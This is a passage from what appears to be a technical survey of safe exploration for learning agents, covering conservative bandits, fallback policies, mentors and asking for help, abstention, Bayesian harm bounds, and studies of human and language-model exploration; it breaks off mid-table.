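In the original invented example, which has no trap, the break-even horizon is 3. If the agent has to use the known plan three times first, it needs at least six repetitions for probing to be worthwhile. With ten repetitions left, this delay reduces the expected gain from probing from 9.2 to 5.6. The agent should still probe as soon as the budget allows.

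Wu and colleagues compare two ways of using the budget. A simple strategy follows the known plan until the budget can cover all the losses that later exploration might cause. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, this multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), which is about 20 for α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, explores whenever a pessimistic estimate of the budget stays at or above zero, and otherwise returns to the known plan. This adds a fixed amount to the guaranteed limit on regret instead of multiplying it.

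Because its pessimistic estimate for an untried action is zero, Conservative UCB with α = 0.1 has to use the known plan nine times before its first probe. An agent with ten repetitions left would make that probe on the last one, when it can no longer use the result. If the requirement applied only at the end of the task and the worst payoff were 6, the agent could probe on the first repetition and still finish with at least 96, well above the required 90.

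*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that, in tasks with several states, going back to the known plan may not rebuild the budget immediately, because the agent may first have to get out of a poor state. It also notes that an agent can't learn while guaranteeing never to do worse than the known plan, so α has to be above zero.

An agent can meet a payoff guarantee and still cause irreversible harm. Breaking the neighbour's pipe doesn't affect the robot's payoff, so the robot can break it and still meet the requirement exactly. It can also meet the requirement and end up in a trap. In a task of 100 repetitions, an agent that earns 10 in each of the first 90 and then nothing has a total of 900, which is still 90% of the 1,000 that the known plan would have earned.

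### Learning from plans that have already succeeded

An agent may be able to learn from risks that other agents have already taken. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers an agent that has no description of what its actions do but has records of plans that worked. The method is intended for tasks where a failed attempt is unacceptable, such as using tiny robots to deliver a drug inside a patient's body.

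The agent uses these records to build a cautious model of each action. It assumes that the action requires every condition that held each time somebody used it, and it counts only the changes it has seen as effects. An ordinary planning program then looks for a plan that works under this model. Stern and Juba prove that any plan it finds will also work in the real world.

Their example has a truck, a package and three places, A, B and C. In the first record, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, takes it to C and unloads it. The agent concludes that the truck can drive from A to B only when the package is at B. Once it has a record of the same drive with the package somewhere else, it drops that condition.

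This lets the agent combine familiar actions from different records into a sequence that nobody has tried, and the guarantee covers the first use. Such a plan can be worthwhile even when N = 1, because the agent gives up nothing to find out whether it works.

The price is that the agent leaves some solvable tasks unsolved. It can never use an action that doesn't appear in the records, and it may refuse a harmless one because of a coincidence. If every recorded crossing of the pond took place on a weekday, and the model includes the day of the week, the agent won't cross on a Saturday. More records remove such conditions. Stern and Juba show that the agent can be confident of solving all but a fraction ε of solvable tasks from the same source after

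(2 ln d) × (A/ε) × (X + log₂(2A/p))

records, where A is the number of actions, X is the number of variables that describe the world, d is the largest number of values a variable can take, and p is the acceptable chance that the records turn out to be inadequate. For the truck, with 12 actions, two variables, at most four values each, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,600. This is enough in the worst case and probably far more than such a simple world needs, but the agent can't tell from a handful of records how much it is missing.

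The proof also assumes that actions have no random effects and that the records include everything relevant. If the records leave out the temperature, the agent may cross the pond during a thaw. "Safe" here means only that the plan reaches its goal. If every successful delivery in the records damaged the neighbour's field, the agent's new plans may damage it too.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

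*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete policy that is safe but not very good, which might come from a simulator or old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent depart from this policy as long as the agent can still fall back on it in time.

The designer limits the total cost of an episode, where cost measures damage or danger separately from reward. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy to the end. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent could try an action with an estimated further cost of 5, but not one with an estimate of 7.

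Between episodes the agent practises in a model learned from its data. A practice run ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. This gives the agent a reason to look for better routes that don't trigger the cautious policy. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain, because better data make the pessimistic estimates less extreme, which allows more actions.

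Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the limit, and that average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a reliably safe starting policy, known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the norm, so it has the same difficulty as SafeOpt. In the experiments, the agent estimated its uncertainty from how much the predictions of several neural networks differed, a practical substitute for the intervals in the proof.

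SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the starting policy had learned in. It earned at least as much reward as every competing method that also stayed within the limit. SOOPER was then used to train a small, real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car stayed within the limit across five training runs, and by the end it earned about twice the reward of the starting policy.

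A limit on expected cost still permits rare disasters. If a wreck has a cost of 20 and the limit is 1, a policy with a 5% chance of a wreck in each episode is acceptable, however many episodes there are. The method also relies on a reset after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work. For an agent with few repetitions left, the fallback is useful from the first episode, but the regret guarantee gives little indication of how soon the agent will improve. The exploration bonus also ignores how many episodes remain, so the agent would keep exploring for information even in the last one.

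### Practising on a copy

An agent can try an action in a simulation without using up a repetition or doing damage, but the result is useful only if the simulation resembles the real world in the respects that matter.

Suppose the unfamiliar plan in the invented example has a 20% chance of being a trap, which makes it too risky to probe for real at any horizon. The agent has a simulator that never reports a trap when there is none, but detects a real trap only some of the time. The agent stays with the known plan if the simulator reports a trap and tries the new plan otherwise. The table shows how often the simulator must detect a real trap for this rule to be better than ignoring the simulator.

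| Repetitions left (N) | Share of traps the simulator must catch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 53% |

A short task needs a more accurate simulator, because the agent has less time to make up for the remaining risk. With ten repetitions left, a simulator that catches 90% of traps is worth 5.4 on average, while one that catches half is worth nothing, because the agent should stay with the known plan whatever the simulation shows. More runs don't help if the simulator leaves out the cause of the danger. For example, a robot can cross a simulated pond a million times without learning about a spring that the programmer didn't know was there.

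If the designer can say how wrong the simulator might be, the agent can allow for the error. Wendl and colleagues describe a starting policy that must be safe in every world that differs from the simulator by no more than a given amount. On the pond, a simulated ice thickness of 14 cm would be enough if the error were at most 3 cm, but not if it could be 5 cm.

People often practise with real equipment in a place where mistakes matter less. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot who flies a model helicopter low enough that it will land safely if the pilot shuts it down, and a driver who learns to handle snow in a wide open space. Because the car and the snow are real, what the driver learns about skidding should carry over to the road, but the driver learns nothing about oncoming traffic in an empty space.

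## When should the agent ask for help or leave an action untried?

An agent that can't safely test whether an action is fatal may be able to ask somebody who already knows. In the problem of the two look-alike worlds, where an untried action either yields 14 every time or is a trap, every rule had a worst-case regret of at least about 2.9 per repetition. Asking which world it is in removes that regret if the answer is truthful.

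A *mentor* is a trusted person or system that the agent can ask to choose an action for it. The agent has to decide when to ask. An agent that always asks never becomes useful on its own, but one that asks only when it expects trouble won't ask about dangers it hasn't thought of.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. The mentor must avoid causing the disaster in question but doesn't have to be an expert at the task, so an existing program that is safe but mediocre would do.

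Mentee keeps two sets of probabilities, one over how the world works and one over how the mentor behaves. Its *expected information gain* from being mentored is how much it expects these probabilities to change on average, measured in bits. If an action's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, trying it once has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. After five successes and five failures, trying it again has an expected gain of only 0.06 bits.

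The probability that Mentee hands over control is

the sum, over m = 1, 2, 3, … and k = 0, …, m − 1, of [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, η × G(m, k)/m),

where G(m, k) is the gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring, and the designer chooses the constant η. The weights add up to 1, so the result is always a probability. Mentee considers stretches of every length because some facts come to light only after several steps in a row. It includes the recent values of G so that a promising stretch, once begun, has a fair chance of reaching its end.

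Cohen and colleagues prove two things about Mentee, both with probability 1:

- **The probability of deferring goes to zero.** Mentee's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. If the probability kept returning above some fixed level, Mentee would gain an infinite amount of information.
- **In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.** Once there is almost nothing left to learn from being mentored, Mentee can predict accurately how well the mentor's behaviour would pay. If its own plan did worse than that, it would notice and change the plan.

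The second guarantee compares Mentee's performance with what the mentor would achieve from Mentee's current position, so a trapped Mentee still meets it. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still enter a trap while exploiting if it wrongly expects the move to bring a high reward.

The test of Mentee used a simulated 10 by 10 grid with walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent fell in. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act on 6.7% of steps. At that rate, a task with ten repetitions of 20 steps each would involve about 13 requests for help.

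The test was favourable because the mentor knew about every trap. The formula also does not include the number of repetitions left. Mentee asks to gain information even when the information could not change what it does, so, given the same beliefs, it is as likely to defer with one repetition left as with a thousand.

### An adviser who avoids traps but seldom does best

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes a stronger assumption about the mentor, which lets an agent come close to the best possible performance measured from the start. The mentor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run payoff still attainable, and so must never enter a trap. In every situation, the mentor must also take one of the best long-run actions with a probability above some fixed ε. In an ordinary bandit problem, where every action is safe, a mentor who chooses at random meets both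 conditions if ε is small enough.

The agent starts with M hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It then works in stretches of fixed length:

1. At the start of a stretch, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and plans as if it were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action here under every hypothesis that remains. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because the adviser never takes an unsafe one.
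3. If the action fails this check, the agent delegates. The adviser acts, and the agent sees both the action and the result.
4. The agent updates its probabilities and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

In the problem of the two worlds, the adviser might take the untried action in the good world but never in the bad one. As soon as the adviser takes it, the agent knows it is safe. If the adviser keeps to the known plan, the agent learns less, because an adviser in the good world might do the same. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely. If an adviser in the good world takes the untried action half the time, the agent must see the adviser choose the known plan five times before the probability of the good world drops below 5%. If the adviser takes the untried action only 10% of the time, the agent must see this 28 times. With ten repetitions left,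 an adviser who can answer a direct question is much more useful than one who only acts.

The fourth step is a calculated risk, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis. The probability that it ever does so is at most about η × (M − 1), where η is the threshold and M is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.01, this is 9%. Without this step, a far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent delegating for a very long time.

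Suppose the agent values each step at γ times the one before, so that roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter to it. Kosoy proves that, for a γ close enough to 1, regret per step is at most

C × [M⁶ × ln M × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. As γ approaches 1, regret per step goes to zero. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon, so a task 10,000 times as long needs about ten times as many.

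The bound is uninformative for short tasks. Take C = 1, four actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 1, with the reward for each step at most 1. With two hypotheses, the bound falls below 1 only when more than about 1,200 steps matter. With ten hypotheses, about 64 million steps must matter. However, the check in the second step works from the start of the task, so an agent with a few hypotheses and a good adviser could use it in a task of any length.

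### Carrying an answer over to similar situations

Kosoy's agent can face only a finite number of situations, so in a long enough task it will meet each important one again. A real robot never meets exactly the same situation twice, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lets the agent apply a mentor's answer about one situation to similar ones.

Its main assumption is *local generalization*. If the mentor would take one action in the present situation and took another in an earlier one, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

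L × (distance between the two situations)

when it uses the earlier action instead of the right one. In an invented example, the mentor approved a crossing when the ice was 20 cm thick, and today it is 18 cm thick. If L is 0.02 per centimetre, relying on the old answer adds at most 4 percentage points to the risk. A medical example in the paper compares a 3 mm spot on an X-ray with a 3.1 mm one. If the danger jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the description of the situation set the two spots far apart.

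At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It guesses what the mentor would do, by a weighted vote among a set of candidate policies.
2. It looks for an earlier situation, within a distance ε of the present one, in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
3. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and stores the answer.
4. If it finds one, it acts on its guess. Now and then it asks a question at random anyway, and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the mentor.

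The second step limits the damage from a wrong guess. The agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action somewhere nearby, so a wrong guess adds at most L × ε to the risk at that step.

The work measures regret against the mentor, with the two starting from the same place and going their separate ways. Unlike Mentee's standard, this counts a trap against the agent for the rest of the task. Over T steps, with n numbers needed to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

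T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor in the regret. Regret per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero as T grows. The table gives the value of this expression, leaving out the other factors, which may make the true limits higher.

| Steps (T) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 32 | 46 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,154 | 6,579 |

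When a situation is described by ten numbers, even after 10,000 steps the limit allows the agent to ask for help at about two-thirds of them. An agent with a short task and mostly new situations will ask nearly every time, which is safe but in effect leaves the mentor to do the job. Answers recorded before the task began would help, and the paper suggests adding them in future work.

The agent also chooses ε according to T. With n = 1, ε is 0.32 for a ten-step task and 0.01 for a 10,000-step task. An agent with a shorter task therefore treats a situation as familiar on a rougher resemblance, because the added risks have fewer steps in which to build up.

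The agent never sees its payoffs, so it can't find a plan better than the mentor's. It also has to measure exactly how much two situations differ in the ways that matter. The paper acknowledges that recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### The price of a question

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* treats regret and the number of questions as separate goals, and notes that it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. An agent that can put the mentor's time on the same scale as its payoffs has a simple answer. It should ask when

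cost of the question < expected loss averted now + (N − 1) × expected gain per later repetition.

The burden of asking includes the mentor's time and any delay. Both terms on the right depend on what the agent would do without the answer, so an answer that couldn't change its choice has no value.

In the invented example with a trap, suppose the agent can ask a mentor who knows whether the unfamiliar plan is a trap. If the probability of a trap, q, is 5% and ten repetitions remain, the agent would probe without asking. If there is a trap, the mentor's answer saves the agent 10 in the present repetition and 10 in each of the nine later ones, so the answer is worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5 on average. The table shows the most the agent should give up for an answer.

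| Repetitions left (N) | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 94 |

With two repetitions left, the agent would keep to the known plan whatever the mentor said. When q is 20%, it would never probe without the mentor's answer, so asking lets it use a better plan that it would otherwise have left untried. As q approaches 1, the value of asking falls back towards zero, because the mentor will almost certainly say no.

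The agent should be willing to give up more reward to ask for help when more repetitions remain, partly because one answer can cover all of them. But some answers cover only the current repetition. Suppose the robot knows that the shortcut gives a reward of 14, but each day there is a 5% chance that the ice is too thin, and today's answer doesn't help predict tomorrow's ice. If the robot can ask only once, today, the answer is worth 0.5 with one repetition left, 1.8 with three, and 3.8 with seven or more. The value still rises at first because a robot with more trips ahead loses more future reward if it falls through the ice. It levels off once the robot wouldn't cross without asking.

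The rule requires a value for q, but a mentor is most useful to an agent that has no reliable estimate of q. Mentee and the agent that asks in unfamiliar situations don't need q, because they ask whenever they are ignorant in some measurable way. They will waste some questions on situations that are new but harmless, though this matters little when the task is short and the mentor is easy to consult.

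### Mentors who are wrong, busy or no wiser than the agent

Advice from a mentor who sometimes overlooks a trap is as useful as a simulator that misses traps equally often. With q at 20% and ten repetitions left, an agent that trusts a mentor who calls everything safe averages 12.6 less than it would with the known plan. Before asking, the agent therefore needs some idea of how likely the mentor is to be right.

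The proofs make different assumptions about the mentor's mistakes. Kosoy's proof allows a mediocre adviser but assumes the adviser never enters a trap, because the agent would then enter it too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* allows the mentor any kind of mistake, but the agent aims only to do nearly as well as the mentor, so it takes on the mentor's risks.

A mentor may also act safely without knowing why. Cohen and colleagues consider letting the agent explore while the mentor blocks any dangerous action. They think this is better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise dangers as they arise, because it interferes less. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor will often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and wouldn't recognise the sequence as dangerous if the agent proposed it. The agent should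 then ask what the mentor would do rather than whether an action is safe. However, a mentor who avoids everything unfamiliar will never show the agent an excellent unfamiliar plan.

The other objection to asking for help is that it takes time. One person can't supervise thousands of robots if each asks on most steps, and an answer is useless if it arrives after the robot has had to act.

### Acting only on familiar ground

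Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what an agent can do when it has no mentor but can always decline to act. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, in which case it gets a reward of 0 and learns nothing, or commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier that can earn at most 1 but lose any amount.

Each situation is a point in space, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The policy has a positive payoff at the origin, and its expected payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent therefore knows that a mistake close to the origin can't do much harm.

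Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. Suppose the payoff is 1 − L × distance, and very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Then an agent that always commits in the first round, as many bandit algorithms do to try everything once, has infinite expected regret.

Caution doesn't always succeed, though. Suppose all T situations lie at distance T. The policy's reward might be 1 in all of them, or it might be 1 − L × T. The agent can find out which only by risking a loss about as large as its total possible gain from the task. In this case, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

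Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes of side T^(−1/(n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions, and keeps an average of the payoffs from each cube. Inside the ball, the agent commits unless

average payoff in the cube + margin for error + L × (diagonal of the cube) < 0.

The agent is therefore cautious outside the ball and optimistic about every cube inside it. The radius grows with T because a longer task gives the agent more time to make up for a loss. With L = 1 and one dimension, the largest possible loss from one mistake, excluding noise, is about 2.8 in a task of ten rounds and 7 in a task of 1,000.

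Expected regret is at most proportional to

(L + σ²) × T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) × (ln T)^(n + 1) + T × (probability that a situation lies outside the ball),

where σ² measures the noise in the payoffs. For any fixed distribution of situations, regret per round goes to zero as T grows. The second term is the price of abstaining, since the policy might have worked well outside the ball.

Over ten rounds, almost all the protection comes from the ball. In two dimensions, the ball holds about 50 cubes, so most situations fall in a cube the agent hasn't tried, and it commits. Even if it kept returning to one cube, it wouldn't learn to stop in time. By a rough calculation for one dimension, with L and the noise variance both set to 1, it would need more than 80 results averaging −1 before it stopped committing there. The regret bound also gives no useful guarantee over so few rounds. An agent that never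 acts has a regret of at most T, and even with the factor L + σ² and the hidden constant both set to 1, the bound's first term in one dimension stays above T until T reaches about 24 million.

An agent with few rounds would do better to set the radius from the largest single loss its owner could bear. It would still need a reliable value for L, which Liaw and Plaut's algorithm also assumes.

### Caution from disagreement

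The agent can train several models on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar, so a designer doesn't have to specify such situations in advance. The agent can then judge an action by averaging only the models' worst few predictions for it.

Suppose a known plan gives a reward of 10, and all ten of an agent's models predict this. For an unfamiliar plan, eight models predict 16 and two predict 0. The average of all ten predictions is 12.8, which is better than the known plan, but the average of the lowest three is 5.3. A cautious agent that goes by the lowest three therefore stays with the known plan, without having to be told that the new one might be dangerous. If more data bring all the models to predict 16, the agent chooses the new plan.

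The designer has to choose how many predictions to average, which sets the degree of caution. If all the models miss the same danger, as they might if none of the data included thin ice, the agent gets no warning. The rule also does not depend on N. If a payoff of 0 were a one-off loss and many repetitions remained, the agent should try the action to learn more, but judging by the worst three predictions would prevent it.

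### A limit on the probability of harm

An agent, or a separate system that checks its actions, could refuse any action whose probability of harm might be too high. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, but *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives an upper limit on it from the posterior over theories.

The derivation starts with a bound on how far evidence can mislead a Bayesian. Suppose the true theory is one of those under consideration and has prior probability P. Because the evidence comes from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior doesn't rise on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. Likewise, for any δ, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × P is at most δ.

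With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that at every step and for every action

true probability of harm ≤ the largest, over all theories, of (posterior × probability of harm under that theory) / (δ × P).

This comparison includes the true theory, whose posterior is at least δ × P, so the true theory's entry is at least as large as the true probability of harm, and therefore so is the largest entry.

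Suppose there are two theories about a pond. If the ice is sound, crossing is harmless, and if it is thin, crossing does harm half the time. The checker knows that the true theory had a prior of at least 0.2, and it sets δ at 0.05, so δ × P is at least 0.01. When the posterior for thin ice is 0.2, the limit on the probability of harm is 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Once measurements have reduced that posterior to 0.001, the limit is 5%.

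A second result lets the checker discard unlikely theories. If it keeps every theory with a posterior of at least α, and α is below δ × P, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The checker can then use the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory as its limit. On the pond, it could drop the thin-ice theory once that theory's posterior fell below 0.009 and put the limit at zero, though the chance of up to 5% that the evidence is misleading would still apply.

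These limits are much stricter than the break-even rule. Under that rule, with q at 5%, the agent in the example with a trap should probe when five or more repetitions remain. A checker that used the first limit, with δ at 5% and a maximum probability of harm of 1%, would forbid the probe until it had evidence about 2,100 times as likely if the plan was safe as if it was a trap. An agent with few repetitions left rarely gets such evidence on its own, but an inspection might provide it. The limit suits harms that the agent's payoff leaves out or that nobody can quantify. It applies to each step, not to the task as a whole, and it fails if the true theory isn't among those the checker considers.

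### When doing nothing also does harm

An agent that abstains, waits for an answer or obeys a strict checker needs something safe to do in the meantime. A delivery robot can stand still, but a surgical robot that stops mid-operation to wait for a surgeon may kill the patient.

If waiting does a fixed amount of harm, the agent can subtract that harm from the value of asking. Suppose an answer is worth 5 to the agent and takes the mentor ten minutes. If the patient's condition gets worse by 0.3 per minute, the delay does 3 units of harm, and the agent should ask as long as the mentor's time is worth less than 2. At 0.6 per minute, the delay alone does 6 units of harm, and the agent should act on its best guess.

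A fixed loss from abstaining is just as easy to handle. If abstaining always has a payoff of −5, the agent can measure every other payoff relative to −5, and Liaw and Plaut's method works as before. The method fails if the harm from abstaining varies from case to case and has no limit. Then neither option is a safe default, and an agent that can't tell which option is safer in a given case faces the two-worlds problem again. The designer has to deal with this before the task starts, for instance by ensuring that the robot can always hand over to somebody in time, or by not giving it tasks in which it can't stop safely.

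## What do people and current AI systems do?

People explore more when they have more choices left, but not in the way an ideal agent would. The clearest evidence comes from the Horizon Task, which Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014). The evidence on AI systems is less direct.

### People with one choice left or six

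About 30 Princeton students each played 320 games with two slot machines. The machines' average payouts differed by 4 to 30 points, and each machine's payouts varied around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each game began with four instructed plays, followed by either one or six free choices, and the screen showed throughout the game how many free choices there would be.

In an ordinary bandit experiment, people soon play the better-looking machine more often, so the machine they know less about usually also looks worse. The instructed plays removed this correlation by requiring the student to play one machine once and the other three times in some games, and each machine twice in others, whatever the machines paid.

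With six choices left, students were more willing to begin with the machine they had played only once. They chose it half the time when its average so far was 8 points lower, as if the information were worth about 8 points. Psychologists call this *directed exploration*. Their first free choices also followed the averages less closely when six choices remained, which is called *random exploration*. Of the 30 students, 25 showed more directed exploration and 28 showed more random exploration.

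Wilson and colleagues measured both changes with one formula. Leaving out any preference for the left or right machine, it is

probability of choosing the less familiar machine = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D + A)/σ)),

where D is that machine's average so far minus the other's, A is the bonus for information, and σ measures how random the choice is. Suppose the two machines are equally familiar, so that A is 0, and one is 10 points ahead. A person with σ = 5 chooses the better-looking machine 88% of the time, and a person with σ = 10 only 73% of the time.

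An ideal agent would also give information a bonus when six choices remain, but a smaller one, and it would add no randomness to its choices. The bonus would be about 4 points, based on a rough calculation with the knowledge gradient. Randomness may still help people, since it takes no calculation and can partly make up for a bonus that is too large or too small.

Both changes also appear in the much larger dataset of *Random Exploration is Random*, which combines results from 1,392 people and about 1.27 million trials. The standard model correctly predicted 81% of first free choices when one choice remained and 73% when six remained. To test whether the extra variability followed a pattern too complicated for the standard model, the researchers trained several kinds of neural network on the same data. The networks fitted the data better overall, but a gap in accuracy of 5 to 8 percentage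 points remained between the two conditions, even when the networks were given the person's identity or the record of earlier games. The gap was also present in people's first game, so practice doesn't explain it.

This makes real randomness more likely but doesn't prove it, because the networks could use only what the experiments had recorded, and the effects of unrecorded factors such as mind-wandering would also look random. Within the six-choice games, choices became more predictable as the end approached, as expected if exploration fades. But even the sixth choice was less predictable than the single free choice in a short game, although N was 1 for both.

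People may also be following a habit that usually works instead of calculating the value of information. In a later version of the task, participants still picked the less familiar machine more often when more choices remained, even when their choices had no influence on the information they received.

### People searching near a danger line

A bad choice in the Horizon Task loses the player a few points. Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, studied a task in which one bad result ended the round. In the first experiment, 61 people played nine rounds of up to ten choices each. They chose among 21 positions on a line, where neighbouring positions had similar payoffs, and they knew one safe position at the start. If a payoff fell below a red line on the screen, the player lost that payoff and every remaining choice in the round. Crossing the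 red line was therefore like falling into a trap, except that the next round began afresh.

Schulz and colleagues analysed the choices using SafeOpt, the algorithm that starts with actions known to be safe and gradually adds more. Suppose the red line is at 5, and a player is confident that one position yields between 7 and 9 and that another, at the edge of the explored area, yields between 5.5 and 6.5. Both are safe. The first might be the best position, while a good result at the second might show that its untried neighbour is safe too. SafeOpt considers both kinds of position. The table shows how much each property multiplied the odds that people would choose a position.

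| Property of the position | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Might be the best | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Might show that other positions are safe | 0.6 | 1.1 |

People stayed within the safe area and looked for good payoffs there, but they did little to expand it. In the first experiment, they were less likely to choose a position if it could have revealed more safe ones. People scored about the same and searched about as close to their previous choice whether 55% or 80% of positions were unsafe.

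The second experiment had 62 participants and a square grid of 121 positions, with a danger line in only half of the rounds. People searched more widely in the rounds without the line, and this lowered their scores. This fits with the Horizon Task, where people gave up more reward for information than it was worth.

Of the rules that Schulz and colleagues compared, picking the position most likely to be above the line best predicted people's choices in the dangerous rounds. People were even more cautious than simulated players that followed this rule. In the second experiment, the simulated players explored more, earned less at first, and overtook people only from about the ninth choice. People therefore lost little by being cautious in such short rounds.

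It might hurt them more in a longer task, but neither experiment varied the number of choices in a round. Schulz and colleagues compare their result with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts and the player gets nothing. People also tend to explore too little in that task.

### Agents that learn to explore from reward alone

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, rewarded an agent only for its payoffs, with no bonus for exploring. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions and rewards.

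After each episode, a new environment replaced the current one with probability 1/n, so each environment lasted n episodes on average. In one set of environments, the agent chose among three levers with unknown success rates. In the other, it crossed a small grid with holes and earned more the faster it reached the goal. The table gives the average payoff, scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and an agent that knows the best policy from the start scores 1.

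| Mean number of episodes (n) | Trained agent, levers | Thompson sampling, levers | Trained agent, grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when the environment doesn't repeat. They may be right, but these scores are weak evidence because they measure payoff, not exploration. When n is 1, no agent can beat chance on the levers. Thompson sampling doesn't take n into account, yet its score falls in much the same way. The trained agent beat Thompson sampling by a wide margin when n was 3 or 10, which is stronger evidence because Thompson sampling tends to explore too much for a short task.

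The chance of a new environment was the same after every episode, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would stop exploring when it knew the last repetition was near.

Memory also mattered, because an agent can't use a result it has forgotten. Rentschler and Roberts kept n at 30 and varied how much of its record the agent could see, measured in tokens (short pieces of text).

| Tokens of memory | Levers | Grids |
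|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | not tested |

The agent needed a longer memory on grids because an episode there takes up more of the record. But more memory didn't always help, since the agent with a memory of 256 tokens did best on the levers.

In another test, Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to value only the reward of the present episode. On the levers it did about as well as before, and its choices still began varied and then settled down. An agent can therefore behave as if it were exploring for the sake of later repetitions even when its training gave them no weight. Rentschler and Roberts suggest, but haven't established, that this happens because the network's value estimates shift erratically with the details of the record, which has much the same effect as the random draws in Thompson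 sampling. On the grids, the change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so valuing later episodes helped there.

The agent also had plenty of safe practice. Its training data came from random actions, so it had already learned what such environments were like without exploring them itself. Falling into a hole did no lasting harm, because the next episode started again from the beginning. In one grid, holes accounted for about 9% of its time steps over the first three episodes and about 0.2% from the eighth onwards.

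### Do language models use a longer horizon?

A language model without special training for the task often settles on an option too early. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem, and told them that number. In one task, the model looked for the highest point of a hidden curve with several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, it explored a branching tree in which some branches gave high rewards at first and then hardly improved, while others started with low rewards and ended with high ones. The third task was a logic puzzle with 15 true-or-false settings.

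Only the best result counted towards the score. A poor query used up a query but didn't lower the score, so caution can't explain a failure to explore. The table compares two models with simple search programs, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Task | Queries | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 36 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Curve | 48 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
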